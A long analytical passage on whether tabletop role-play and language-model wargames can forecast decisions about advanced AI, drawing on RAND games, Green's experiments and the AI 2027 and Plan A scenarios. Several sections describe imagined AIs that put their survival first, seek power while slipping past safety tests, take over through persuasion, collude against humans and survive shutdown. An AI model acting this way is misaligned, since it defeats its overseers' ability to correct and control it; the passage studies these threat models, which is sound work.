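Players have nothing of their own at stake. Someone playing the American president doesn't answer to voters, generals or allies, and so may be more willing to risk a war over Taiwan. But the same freedom can make a player more principled than the real leader. A player can halt a company's training run without risking the staff, investors and job that a real chief executive might lose. Readers therefore can't assume that real leaders would be either calmer or more reckless than players.

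Players also have very little time. In April 1956 thirteen people, including three senior American diplomats, spent almost all their working hours on one RAND game about the Cold War, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's early games. That comes to about 2,000 person-hours, compared with 48 for a four-hour session of the AI 2027 exercise with twelve people. A president with two weeks to answer a Chinese offer can ask for more intelligence, let tempers cool and reconsider, while a player has to decide by the end of the turn.

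People who spend an afternoon on a game may want something to happen in it, and so may the organisers. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three RAND games about imagined European crises set in the late 1960s. In one, the Soviet team was ready to accept American terms. The control team, which ran the game and played every other country, then changed a third country's actions to keep the crisis going.

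Most players have never met the leaders they play. At The Curve, Mowshowitz had to guess how far Sam Altman would go on safety. Averch and Lavin thought their players lacked the knowledge and experience of real officials, especially those of other countries. Their Soviet teams mostly answered each American move with an equivalent one, which anyone can do without understanding Soviet leaders. Orders also take effect too easily in games, because nobody plays the officials who delay or undercut a president's decisions.

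Averch and Lavin concluded that crisis games have "poor predictive qualities". They added, fairly, that other ways of studying crises have similar limits. A scenario author working alone has no more at stake than a player and usually knows the leaders no better.

### Experiments with disguised conflicts

Role-play could have all these flaws and still predict decisions better than the alternatives. The best direct evidence comes from Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, took real conflicts with known outcomes, disguised most of them, and asked people to choose the actual decision from a short list.

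Some participants, mostly students, read about a conflict and used their own judgement to forecast its outcome. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, received the same material by email. Other students acted the conflict out. Each read and adopted one role before reading about the conflict, then met the other characters to negotiate, usually for an hour or less. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

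In one case, ten students played the policy committee of a steel company that was deciding whether to buy zero, one or two new plants. Green based the case on a documentary about British Steel, which had bought two.

Across six conflicts, 64% of 158 role-plays produced the decision made in the real conflict. Game theorists were right in 37% of their 99 forecasts, and people using unaided judgement in 28% of 207. Random guessing would have scored 27%. The game theorists beat the role-players in only one conflict, by 84% to 76%. That conflict was between a drug company's board and the consumers of one of its drugs, and nobody played the consumers. Green left it out of later comparisons because the two sides never interacted.

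Critics suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to forecast. It reports the combined results as the percentage of forecasts that were correct.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
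|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners dispute pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steel company considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
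| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and their managers dispute pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts, and its accuracy improved when Green combined the groups. The most common role-play decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three. Few people had expected this. The 77 academics, students and practitioners Green had asked to predict each method's accuracy gave median guesses of 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

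In *Role thinking* (2009), Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who had run many of the earlier role-play experiments, tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students to think through how each party would see the situation before forecasting its decision. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time.

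This result is a problem for anyone who writes scenarios alone. An author who thinks hard about what China's leader would want, and then what the American president would want, is doing what the naval postgraduates did, and their forecasts were barely better than guesses. Having other people respond seems to help, which supports the decision by Kokotajlo and his co-authors to run sessions.

Green also describes a role-play at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, in which executives played the managers of competing generators in a newly divided market. They behaved so differently from how they expected the real market to behave that they ignored the results. A manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened, at some cost to the company. But companies have less reason to tell researchers about a role-play that they ignored and that turned out to be wrong.

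### How far to trust the experiments

The comparison with game theorists is weaker than it looks. Only 21 of the 558 people Green first approached sent usable forecasts, and many of those 21 may not have applied game theory. Five economics students rated how much the forecasters' explanations applied game theory, and the average score was 2.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. But this doesn't affect the comparison that matters most for scenario writing, between people who act out a conflict and people who only read about it. In the combined results, the people who acted out the conflict were right twice as often as those who only read about it.

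A description written after the event could also contain hints about the outcome. Green compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over, and recommended more tests on unresolved conflicts. Such hints could raise everyone's score, but they do less to explain the gap between methods, since all the forecasters had the same material.

Green and Armstrong produced most of this evidence. In 2005 Green reported that he could find no other research comparing reasonable ways of forecasting decisions in conflicts. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a commentary on the first study, Armstrong argued that biases in the study's design had favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play was probably larger. But Armstrong had supplied the role-play results for four of the six conflicts, so he was hardly a neutral judge. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green replied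 that the other commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion. A replication by people with no stake in role-play would be more useful than this exchange.

Accuracy also varied widely between conflicts. Only two of the eight had a national government as a party. In the dispute over the Euphrates, both countries were massing troops and Iraq was threatening to bomb a Syrian dam. Students who wanted an eventful game could have started a war, yet nine of the ten groups correctly chose the peaceful outcome, in which Syria released more water. In the other, the Dutch government gave in to its artists. Only four of 14 groups predicted this, although nine more chose something similar.

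### From a short list to an open story

Green's participants chose from three to six options. Someone else had already decided what the conflict was about, who mattered and at what point the decision would come. In a session of the AI 2027 exercise, the players and facilitator have to work this out as they go, and the real decision may be one that none of them has thought of.

The steel company is probably the closest match to a group in *AI 2027*. Like the Oversight Committee, it has about ten powerful people with conflicting interests who must make a high-stakes choice. Ten of the 17 student groups reached the company's real decision. That is much better than guessing, but an author who ran only one session would have had a 41% chance of seeing the wrong result.

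Errors also accumulate over a longer story. If every decision in a chain were as predictable as Green's average conflict, and the errors were independent, one session would get three decisions in a row right 24% of the time and five in a row 9%. Combining the results of several groups would help, as it did for Green, but an author rarely has ten groups facing the same decision.

Students playing nurses and managers in a pay dispute can draw on what they already know, because most people have some idea of how the two sides argue. But nobody has seen a president respond to a company whose AI does the work of 50,000 engineers. The experiments cannot show whether role-play keeps its advantage when players have so little experience to draw on, and none of the parties in them was an AI.

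Scenario authors can also use structured analogies, an easier method in which forecasters systematically compare a conflict with similar ones from the past. Green tested this method too in his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. Forecasters using it were right 45% of the time, less often than role-players but more often than people without a formal method. An author wondering whether a president would take over an AI company could start with past government takeovers of private companies. Good analogies may be scarce for the later parts of *AI 2027*, when the main characters are AIs.

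### RAND's disagreement over crisis games

RAND's staff were arguing about whether players behave like real leaders long before anyone wrote a scenario about advanced AI. In the mid-1950s, two RAND departments designed rival games about the Cold War, with very different results.

The mathematicians wanted a game for testing strategies. Their players jointly managed 19 countries under fixed rules for trade, alliances and war. Under the game's table of losses, a first attack with hydrogen bombs would typically destroy half of a country's capital and 30% of its population. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both. The final game also ended in atomic war.

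The social scientists thought this absurd. In their game, specialists on each region played governments, moved in secret and could try anything reasonable. Referees called the Committee on Nature added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. They played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956 and never had a nuclear war. W. P. Davison, who later ran a version at MIT, noticed that people who called for bold policies in their classes or publications became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

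*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that realism made the difference because it engaged the players' emotions and consciences. This is plausible, but the games also differed in their secrecy, their rules and probably their players' knowledge of foreign governments, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. It still shows how much a game's design can change what apparently sensible people do. The social scientists' players acted more like the leaders of the time, none of whom used nuclear weapons.

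Even so, the game's advocates did not present it mainly as a forecasting tool. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) valued such games for teaching, for trying out strategies before using them in practice, and for finding questions that need research.

Averch and Lavin report that the Soviet teams in their games of the 1960s kept up a confrontation for longer than the Soviet Union had in any real crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Soviet Union could have answered American pressure by putting pressure on Berlin, but it did not. This is a rare direct comparison between players and the government they represented, and the players were more aggressive.

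Averch and Lavin thought the rules were partly responsible. The two sides could communicate only through formal notes and a hotline, and the control team screened both. Real governments also use ambassadors, private messages and unofficial contacts whom they can later disown. Without these, each team found it hard to learn what the other wanted, and a diplomatic note with no military move behind it looked weak. The Americans tended to apply too little pressure at first and too much later.

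Sessions about AI can make the same mistake when one person speaks for each government and has only a few minutes to negotiate. If the players for America and China go to war, an author should ask whether they had any chance to talk privately first. A facilitator could test whether this matters by giving the two players ten minutes to talk privately in some sessions and not in others.

In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, all at RAND, circulated drafts about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games. Levine and Schelling were economists, and Jones had designed the procedures of the three games that Averch and Lavin describe. Levine thought the issues were still current when he republished the whole exchange in *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a short account of the exchange, particularly recommends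 Schelling's defence of the technique.

Schelling's best-known argument for games, made in a 1987 essay, is that no one, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent in a game can do one of those things, and the player then has to deal with it. Schelling thought this was the one quality that gave games an advantage over analysis.

Schelling's defence does not require players to choose as leaders would. If someone playing China hides a datacentre on a ship, a scenario's author learns that China could do this, even if the player is nothing like a Chinese official, but not how likely it is. The defence therefore supports using sessions to collect possible moves, which is close to what RAND does now, much more than it supports using them to decide which move goes into the story.

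Vietnam is the most famous case in which leaders supposedly ignored a game that was right. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* recounts how senior American officers used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam, probably in one of the Pentagon's SIGMA games. Not bombing produced better results than limited or full-scale bombing, but the government ignored the finding. The war went badly for the United States, but nobody knows whether it would have gone better without the bombing, because the government never tried that. The officers were also testing a strategy, whereas Green's students were trying to reproduce a decision, so a game could correctly show that bombing would fail and still be a poor guide to whether a president would order it.

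### Who comes to play

Some of the AI Futures Project's past players know their roles very well. An OpenAI researcher playing the leading company's safety team may need hardly any imagination, but would be guessing when playing China's leader or an American general.

Players also choose to take part, and people who spend four hours on a game about superintelligence are more likely than most to think that superintelligence is coming and could be dangerous. They may make their characters realise this earlier than real leaders would. They may also play officials as more short-sighted than real officials are, because many people in AI safety expect governments to be slow.

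Evidence from nuclear games suggests that the choice of players matters. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* recounts political scientist Reid Pauly's study of 26 games played at MIT between 1958 and 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the games. Many of the players were diplomats, military officers or civilian nuclear strategists, and they were more reluctant to use the weapons than the other players were. Nearly two thirds of the participants whose reactions Pauly counted described their emotional involvement as intense or extreme, so players can feel pressure even without a personal stake.

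If the same difference holds for AI, sessions full of researchers and policy staff may produce more wars than real officials would. This fits what Mowshowitz heard at The Curve, that the one earlier session with national security players had gone more hopefully. That is a secondhand account of a single session, and players can be cautious about nuclear weapons without being cautious about AI. Still, both pieces of evidence suggest the same difference, and running five more sessions with former officials would not be difficult.

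The finding in Green's thesis that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy does not necessarily contradict this, because most of his experts were forecasting from a written description and nearly all his role-players were students. For the nurses' dispute, Green did arrange two groups of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither group reached agreement in the hour and a half they had, but both chose the real decision when Green asked how the talks would have ended. The student groups were right 80% of the time, so two correct answers are almost no evidence of whether experience helps.

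In the third set of steel company games, Green gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial and planning roles to those who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups were right, compared with five of the nine in which he had assigned roles at random. Casting may matter less when the players all come from the same university and the written role contains most of what they need to know.

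The most useful change to the AI 2027 exercise might be to have former diplomats and China specialists play the two governments, while AI researchers continue to play the companies. Averch and Lavin similarly proposed in 1964 that experts on the Soviet Union be put on the Soviet team.

### Comparing players with governments in 2026

Real governments have begun to make the kinds of decisions players have made for years. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, and in November they held talks in Shenzhen. This at first seems more cooperative than most games of Intelligence Rising, in which players rarely agreed to slow down.

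But players negotiate too, as the American and Chinese teams did in the online game that ended with nuclear strikes. The games' more pessimistic result is that at least one side usually cheats, and it is too early to tell whether that will be true of the talks that began in September. The conditions also differ, and a government facing the pressures at the start of the AI 2027 exercise might abandon promises it had made at a summit.

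People could also easily choose the comparison after the fact, pointing to the sessions in which governments talked if they trust the games, or to the wars if they doubt them. JD Vance's doubts about a pause raise the same problem, because they match what many players have said, but no one had written down in advance what would count as a mismatch.

Organisers could avoid this by recording players' moves before the real decision and scoring them afterwards. Suppose ten groups received the same briefing on the US–China talks. People not involved in running the groups would list the possible results, perhaps a treaty with inspections, a written statement without them, further talks, or a breakdown by a given date. The organisers would publish the groups' decisions straight away, with predictions from experienced forecasters who had read the same briefing but not played.

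One such test would prove very little, but the organisers could repeat it with export controls, court cases and companies' decisions about whether to release a model. If role-players were right 60% of the time and forecasters 30%, as in Green's experiments, about 40 decisions would give a four in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Role-play might do less well against good forecasters than it did against students, which matters for a project whose authors include one of the most successful competitive forecasters.

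These tests can cover only decisions that governments and companies face soon. For later decisions, organisers could record what players do under stated conditions, such as the theft of a leading model, and score those moves against real leaders' decisions if the conditions ever arise. Lifland and Kokotajlo have already graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025. They could grade their players in the same way, provided that someone at each session records each player's choices and reasons before the real decision is known.

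## Can a person play an AI more capable than any person?

Nobody can draw on experience to play a superintelligence, as a former diplomat can to play a president. This is a serious problem for *AI 2027*, because its race ending depends on Agent-4 building a successor loyal to it, and its slowdown ending depends on Agent-4 staying passive. A session can help an author judge either step only if the person playing the AI chooses roughly as such a system would.

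### Steven Adler's session

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a 2025 session and wrote about it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, drawing on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Adler's character grew more capable in every round, including at training stronger AIs. The group hoped to reach a peaceful ending, or at least to learn something from failing to reach one.

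The alignment roll gave Adler an AI that would put its own survival first. A person can play this goal fairly easily, since everyone understands wanting to survive. The goal also makes the character's behaviour depend on the other players. As long as nobody threatens the AI, its survival and humanity's good may not conflict, but if someone proposes shutting it down, it has to choose between them.

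Adler acknowledged his limits in the role: "My plans are probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up." He still felt that he had learned what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, and the exercise changed his view of AI risk. His account is good evidence that the role affects the person playing it, but weaker evidence about AI, especially as he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as intended.

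### When the player is too weak

The gap between the player and the AI character widens during a session. At the start, the AI codes as well as the best engineers but is not better than people at everything, so a person can make a fair attempt at its decisions. By September 2027 in the AI Futures Project's story, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed. In a turn that covers one month, each copy does about four years of thinking, while the player has half an hour. The AI player's early moves are therefore more trustworthy than the late ones, although the late ones probably matter more to the ending.

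Much of that thinking would go into AI research, which the facilitator can advance on a schedule. But the player has to come up with the strategy, and may miss good options. One of the story's authors suggested that players might have lacked the imagination to try a reader's ideas for Agent-4.

An author therefore learns more from an AI player's successes than from the failures. If a plan that one person thought up in half an hour gets past the company's safety team, a more capable planner could probably have managed it too, and the session may have exposed a weakness worth fixing. If the plan fails and people stay in control, that is only weak reassurance, because a better plan might have worked. A success isn't conclusive either, since the person playing the safety team also had only half an hour, and a real company could put a whole department on the problem.

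Kokotajlo and his co-authors draw a comparison with chess, where someone who can't predict a master's moves can still predict who will win. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)), or about 91% of the available points. A facilitator could similarly work around the limits of the person playing the AI by letting them name an aim and giving it high odds of success without asking for a plan.

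Chess ratings come from the results of many games under fixed rules, but no AI has a record of taking over governments that a facilitator could use to estimate its odds. Success might also depend on things that intelligence can't quickly supply, such as factories or an official's willingness to listen.

The co-authors prefer a concrete guess to an abstract claim, which gives critics something specific to challenge. A reader could question Agent-4's passivity only because the story described what Agent-4 did and failed to do. But the detail does not make the guess more likely to be correct, and a vivid plan can leave people thinking they would be safe if they blocked that one plan.

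### When the AI is too strong

A facilitator can also make the opposite mistake and give the AI abilities that nobody has measured. Persuasion is probably the most important example. In one later session of the exercise, AIs effectively took over the world through persuasion early in the game, when they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. Everyone with real power needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs exploited any conflict between people. People under their influence could also rewrite the document that set out how the AIs should behave, which could make a fairly obedient AI dangerous. One participant was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in these games.

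Some plot steps do not require unusual persuasion. At The Curve, Mowshowitz thought the AIs only had to seem helpful for people to hand decisions over to them. But when a step requires superhuman persuasion, no player can demonstrate it, so someone has to rule that it worked. If the facilitator tells the president's player that the AI's argument was convincing, the facilitator is making the president's decision.

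The Washington players in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gave the AI that survived their shutdown even more credit, thinking it might win through "something we'd never even think of". Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted to avoid this kind of abstract claim. It may be true, but no defence the players could have built would be evidence against it. A session that ends on such a judgment therefore does little to show whether a faster or more thorough shutdown would have worked.

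A human player can still expose problems that do not depend on superhuman ability. In the later session with the persuasive AIs, the AI character sought power but kept to some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed the power-seeking because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The participant knew of no really good tests for power-seeking or persuasion. A real company can check its tests for the same gap without knowing how clever a superintelligence would be.

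### One AI or millions

*AI 2027* makes the role easier by treating a huge number of copies as one character. When OpenBrain's staff talk about what "Agent-4" did or thinks, they mean the whole collective. One person can play such a collective naturally, but it is not clear that real AIs would act as one.

One reader expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate aims. He thought training would mainly set limits on what an AI did, so two copies of the same model with different instructions would be different characters.

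Someone familiar with the later session replied that control of the computing power is what matters, and that a handful of factions held most of it. OpenAI's AI copies, for example, had nearly identical instructions, written so that they would work together for the company. The players had also tried to represent the small factions, as far as that is possible with millions of goals. During one phase, the best model was not public, and a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another phase, the public could use the best AIs too. Public access did not change the outcome much, though it might have if there had been a pause.

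The reply makes a good case for having a few main AI factions, but it does not show that the copies within a faction would stay united, particularly against the company running them. In the published story, Agent-4's copies need to communicate to stay united. In the slowdown ending, isolated older versions contradict one another under questioning. A person playing a faction never has this problem, because every copy shares the player's memory and intentions.

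If one person plays every AI, that person also decides the outcome of every negotiation between AIs. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the Chinese AI's misaligned goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's, so the two aren't automatically allies, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans. One person playing both could make that deal immediately. Two players with secret goals would each have to decide whether to trust the other, and either might gain more by exposing the other to its government. Since the deal leads to human extinction in the story, it would be worth adding a second AI player to see how often the two agree.

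The same change would help with a problem raised in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The paper distinguishes a betrayal by every copy of a model at once from a single copy going rogue, and describes the second as practically guaranteed unless people change course. The danger from that copy would depend on what opposes it. Well-behaved AIs might be able to stop it, but perhaps only if people let them act at superhuman speed, which means giving them more power. If one person plays both the rogue and the AIs defending against it, that person decides who wins.

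### Language models playing governments

Some researchers have let language models play instead of people. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced software that let models, people or both carry out every stage of a written wargame. One of its test cases was a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. Most of the better-documented experiments cast models as human leaders, so they are only indirect evidence of how an AI might act on its own behalf.

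*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) compares people with GPT-4 in the same crisis. In December 2023, nine people at George Mason University played deputies on the US National Security Council. The crisis began when an American destroyer broke down near Taiwan and Chinese ships surrounded it. GPT-4 played the same nine deputies in a parallel game. Each game had three turns of about 40 minutes, and one human team played China in both, responding to each council separately.

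The human council threatened force, ordered offensive cyber operations and sent the navy to escort merchant ships, while GPT-4 relied mostly on diplomacy and defence. China backed down when it faced the human council, but seized two small Taiwanese islands in preparation for a full invasion when it faced GPT-4. However, there was only one game of each kind, and Americans played China. Jaffer and Jones also acknowledge that the China team was not fully separated from the human council's discussions, and that GPT-4 left some questions unanswered.

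In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Random accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

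Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of these cases an accident had worsened an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Deadlines also made a large difference in the 18 games between different models.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
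|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so reliably restrained that its opponents learned to escalate against it. When it faced certain defeat at a fixed time, it escalated sharply and usually won. Payne cannot completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it, because some crises always had a deadline and others never did. The result is still relevant to anyone running a session, because players who know that the game ends at five o'clock have a deadline that their characters do not.

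The rules may account for some of the aggression. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain wins the game. A model that concedes while its opponent attacks will normally lose territory.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives in a five-turn Arctic crisis. Its instructions penalised escalation. ChatGPT combined military, economic and legal pressure coherently and stayed below the level of open conflict, but it never made a nuclear threat. Specialists on Russia thought it was too logical and measured for the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty and partly to training text, which tends to produce reasoned, consensus-style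 answers.

The models and the crises also differed, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the rules. Still, models escalated readily in the game that rewarded it, while the model that faced a penalty held back. An author would want to see the same model play under both sets of rules before drawing conclusions about AI from either result.

### Language models playing AI companies

An open-source simulation from 2026 comes closer to the subject of *AI 2027*. In it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek compete for computing power, money and influence, and each company's own model plays the role of that company. Each turn covers a year, and each company can take up to two actions from a list of seven, such as buying computing power or lobbying its government. Panels of three models check the moves, then score each company's behaviour and the state of the world.

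The designers ran dozens of games, each only three turns long, and regard their findings as preliminary. The world scored better in runs where the companies sent each other messages. But the companies were always truthful about their actions, so the designers could not tell whether messages would still help if a company lied. The scoring formula also strongly affected the results. The companies bought more computing power when it gave more weight to resources, and showed more restraint when it gave more to good behaviour.

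An author could easily mistake a game like this for a forecast of how the four companies will behave. Claude has read a great deal about Anthropic, but it does not have the company's investors or board, and the designers set its aims.

### What repetition adds

Models can play far more games than people can. If an event happens in about half of 25 independent games, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points. With 1,000 games it falls to about 3 points, so an author who varied the starting position could detect a fairly small effect on the outcome.

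*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) takes this approach, comparing a basic game of conflict with versions that have more than two powers, a fixed end or communication between the players. Claiming that models behave as human leaders or states do is not its main aim. This is sensible, because the margin of error covers only chance variation in what a particular model does under particular instructions.

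The choice of model and instructions can matter much more than chance. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis, the reverse of what happened at George Mason. Running either game another thousand times would not show which result is closer to how real governments behave. The language the models play in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's models played only in English, and asks whether the cultural associations of other languages could make models more restrained.

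### Acting out stories about AI

A language model told that it is a misaligned superintelligence may reproduce what people have already written about such characters rather than show what a real one would do. According to the AI Futures Project, a model that learns to predict text learns to simulate the many kinds of author who might have written it. The project thinks this explains why science-fiction tropes turn up in the behaviour of real AI systems.

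Payne answers a similar criticism, that his models were only repeating Cold War patterns. Each model kept its own style whichever country it led, and the three behaved very differently in the same situations. He argues that if they had been copying history, they would have managed their crises carefully and stopped short of nuclear use. This is a good argument that the models weren't simply copying events, but it works less well against the possibility that they were imitating what people wrote, because Cold War strategists often discussed tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne mentions that literature as a possible reason for the models' choices.

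Imitation would not always make a model a bad guide to how real AIs would act. If real AIs pick up some of their habits from fiction, a model acting out a story shows something that could happen. But the AI Futures Project expects later training to distort a model's initial character. Agent-4 gets its drives from a huge amount of training on long, difficult tasks. A model that has only read a description of Agent-4 has not been through that training, so it is playing a part, as Adler was.

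Models may be more useful as advisers to the person in the AI role. After the George Mason game, the human players said they would probably have considered, and often adopted, some of GPT-4's ideas if anyone had raised them. These included evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. A person playing the AI could ask several models for options each turn and choose the one that best serves the character's goals. If the facilitator kept the lists, an author could later distinguish moves that players had rejected from moves that nobody had thought of.

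## Can sessions tell a better plan from a worse one?

*AI 2027* describes what its authors expected to happen. *AI 2040: Plan A*, released on 9 July 2026 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and two new co-authors, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, describes what they think governments should do. Sessions are harder to use for a recommendation than for a forecast. A forecaster wants to know what players usually do, but someone recommending a plan needs to compare how things go under that plan with how they go under another.

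### What Plan A proposes

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030, when companies would otherwise have built it, to 2040.

Kokotajlo set out four principles in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. First, governments would stop companies from letting AIs rapidly improve themselves. Second, companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Third, firms in other countries could then catch up, so nobody would have a monopoly on the best AI. Fourth, each side would be able to destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal. One way to do this is to use chips that stop working unless the rival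 keeps sending a code. If the deal collapsed, neither side could use years of extra computing power to race even faster than before.

AI development continues under the deal until the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts. The governments then pause development and put these AIs to work on alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), safety at this stage depends mainly on keeping the AIs in guarded data centres, which might contain an expert-level AI but would not contain a superintelligence.

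The authors compare Plan A with four other courses that a president could take in 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to slow down, and each side can check on the other |
| B | Slows down by a few months and sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead |
| C | Slows down only as far as its lead over China allows |
| D | Lets its companies race at full speed |
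| S | Seeks a halt to all frontier AI development |

They also wrote short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, in which negotiations with China fail because the United States will not let China check whether it is keeping its promises. The authors chose that outcome, whereas in a session the American player could change course and offer inspections.

### What the authors recommend and what they predict

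The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt Plan A but does not expect them to, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%. It does predict what would happen if they did. In the story, America makes only good choices by assumption, while other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

Readers have found it hard to tell Plan A's recommendations from its predictions. Under the plan, for example, Americans who lose their jobs to AI receive a citizens' dividend, and people abroad receive a smaller one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors recommend a dividend, but that the smaller foreign payment is their guess at what politicians would do. The researcher Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan, called the general problem "selective optimism". Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026)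 reports that many readers shared this criticism, but defends the authors, arguing that any story has to mix hope with realism.

A session that starts with the deal in place can test only the plan's predicted effects. But the value of recommending a plan also depends on how likely governments are to adopt it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a plan. Kokotajlo puts it at about 15% under Plan A, a reduction of 35 percentage points. If Plan A has a 10% chance of adoption, it lowers the overall risk by 0.1 × 35, or 3.5 points. A modest plan that would cut the risk by only 10 points, but has a 40% chance of adoption, lowers it by 4. Sessions that assume adoption would still make Plan A look far better.

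### A gap that writing exposed

Scenario scrutiny is the AI Futures Project's name for testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy works. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each actor is acting in its own best interests given what the others are doing.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which AI Futures Project posted while it was still writing Plan A, gives an example from the team's own drafts. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking what each side was doing, and that much of this technology did not exist. So it added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop the technology, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. The problem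 also changed which policies the team wanted governments to pursue first.

This documented change came from writing rather than play. Kokotajlo has since told 80,000 Hours that governments could start today by sending people to check that the chips are cold and switched off. He described the problem as the chips being unable to serve customers in the meantime.

A session might have exposed the same gap, since a player for China would probably ask how anyone could tell whether the Americans had stopped. But the facilitator might rule that inspections work, and play would continue. Players who saw the problem could do little about it, because most sessions start a few months before AI automates AI research, and Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would take 6 to 18 months. A writer can go back two years in the story and start the programme in time.

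The AI Futures Project does see a use for sessions in this kind of test. Because each player pursues the goals of one role, sessions tend to produce stories in which nobody ignores an obvious opportunity. A reader objected that real governments often act against their interests, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The AI Futures Project agreed that they sometimes do, but considered it a weakness in a plan to work only when a major actor behaves that way.

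Plan A does fairly well by this standard, since it argues that almost everyone, including the president, has reason to fear an uncontrolled AI or a rival who controls one. Yet it gives the plan at most a 20% chance, so it evidently doesn't expect governments to see their interests this way in time.

The AI Futures Project lists tabletop exercises among the influences on Plan A, along with conversations with experts and policymakers and experience at OpenAI. Kokotajlo's clearest change of mind since publication is that the story should perhaps have shown the United States seriously regulating its own companies before it made a deal with China, as he told Lawfare in August 2026. But he had told 80,000 Hours a week earlier that he was persuaded mostly by feedback from various people.

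Readers have pointed out other gaps. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post thought the authors had overlooked an obvious possibility, that the US government would take over the AI companies. This should come up readily in sessions, since Kokotajlo says they usually include a power struggle between the president and the companies.

### Sessions that begin with an agreement

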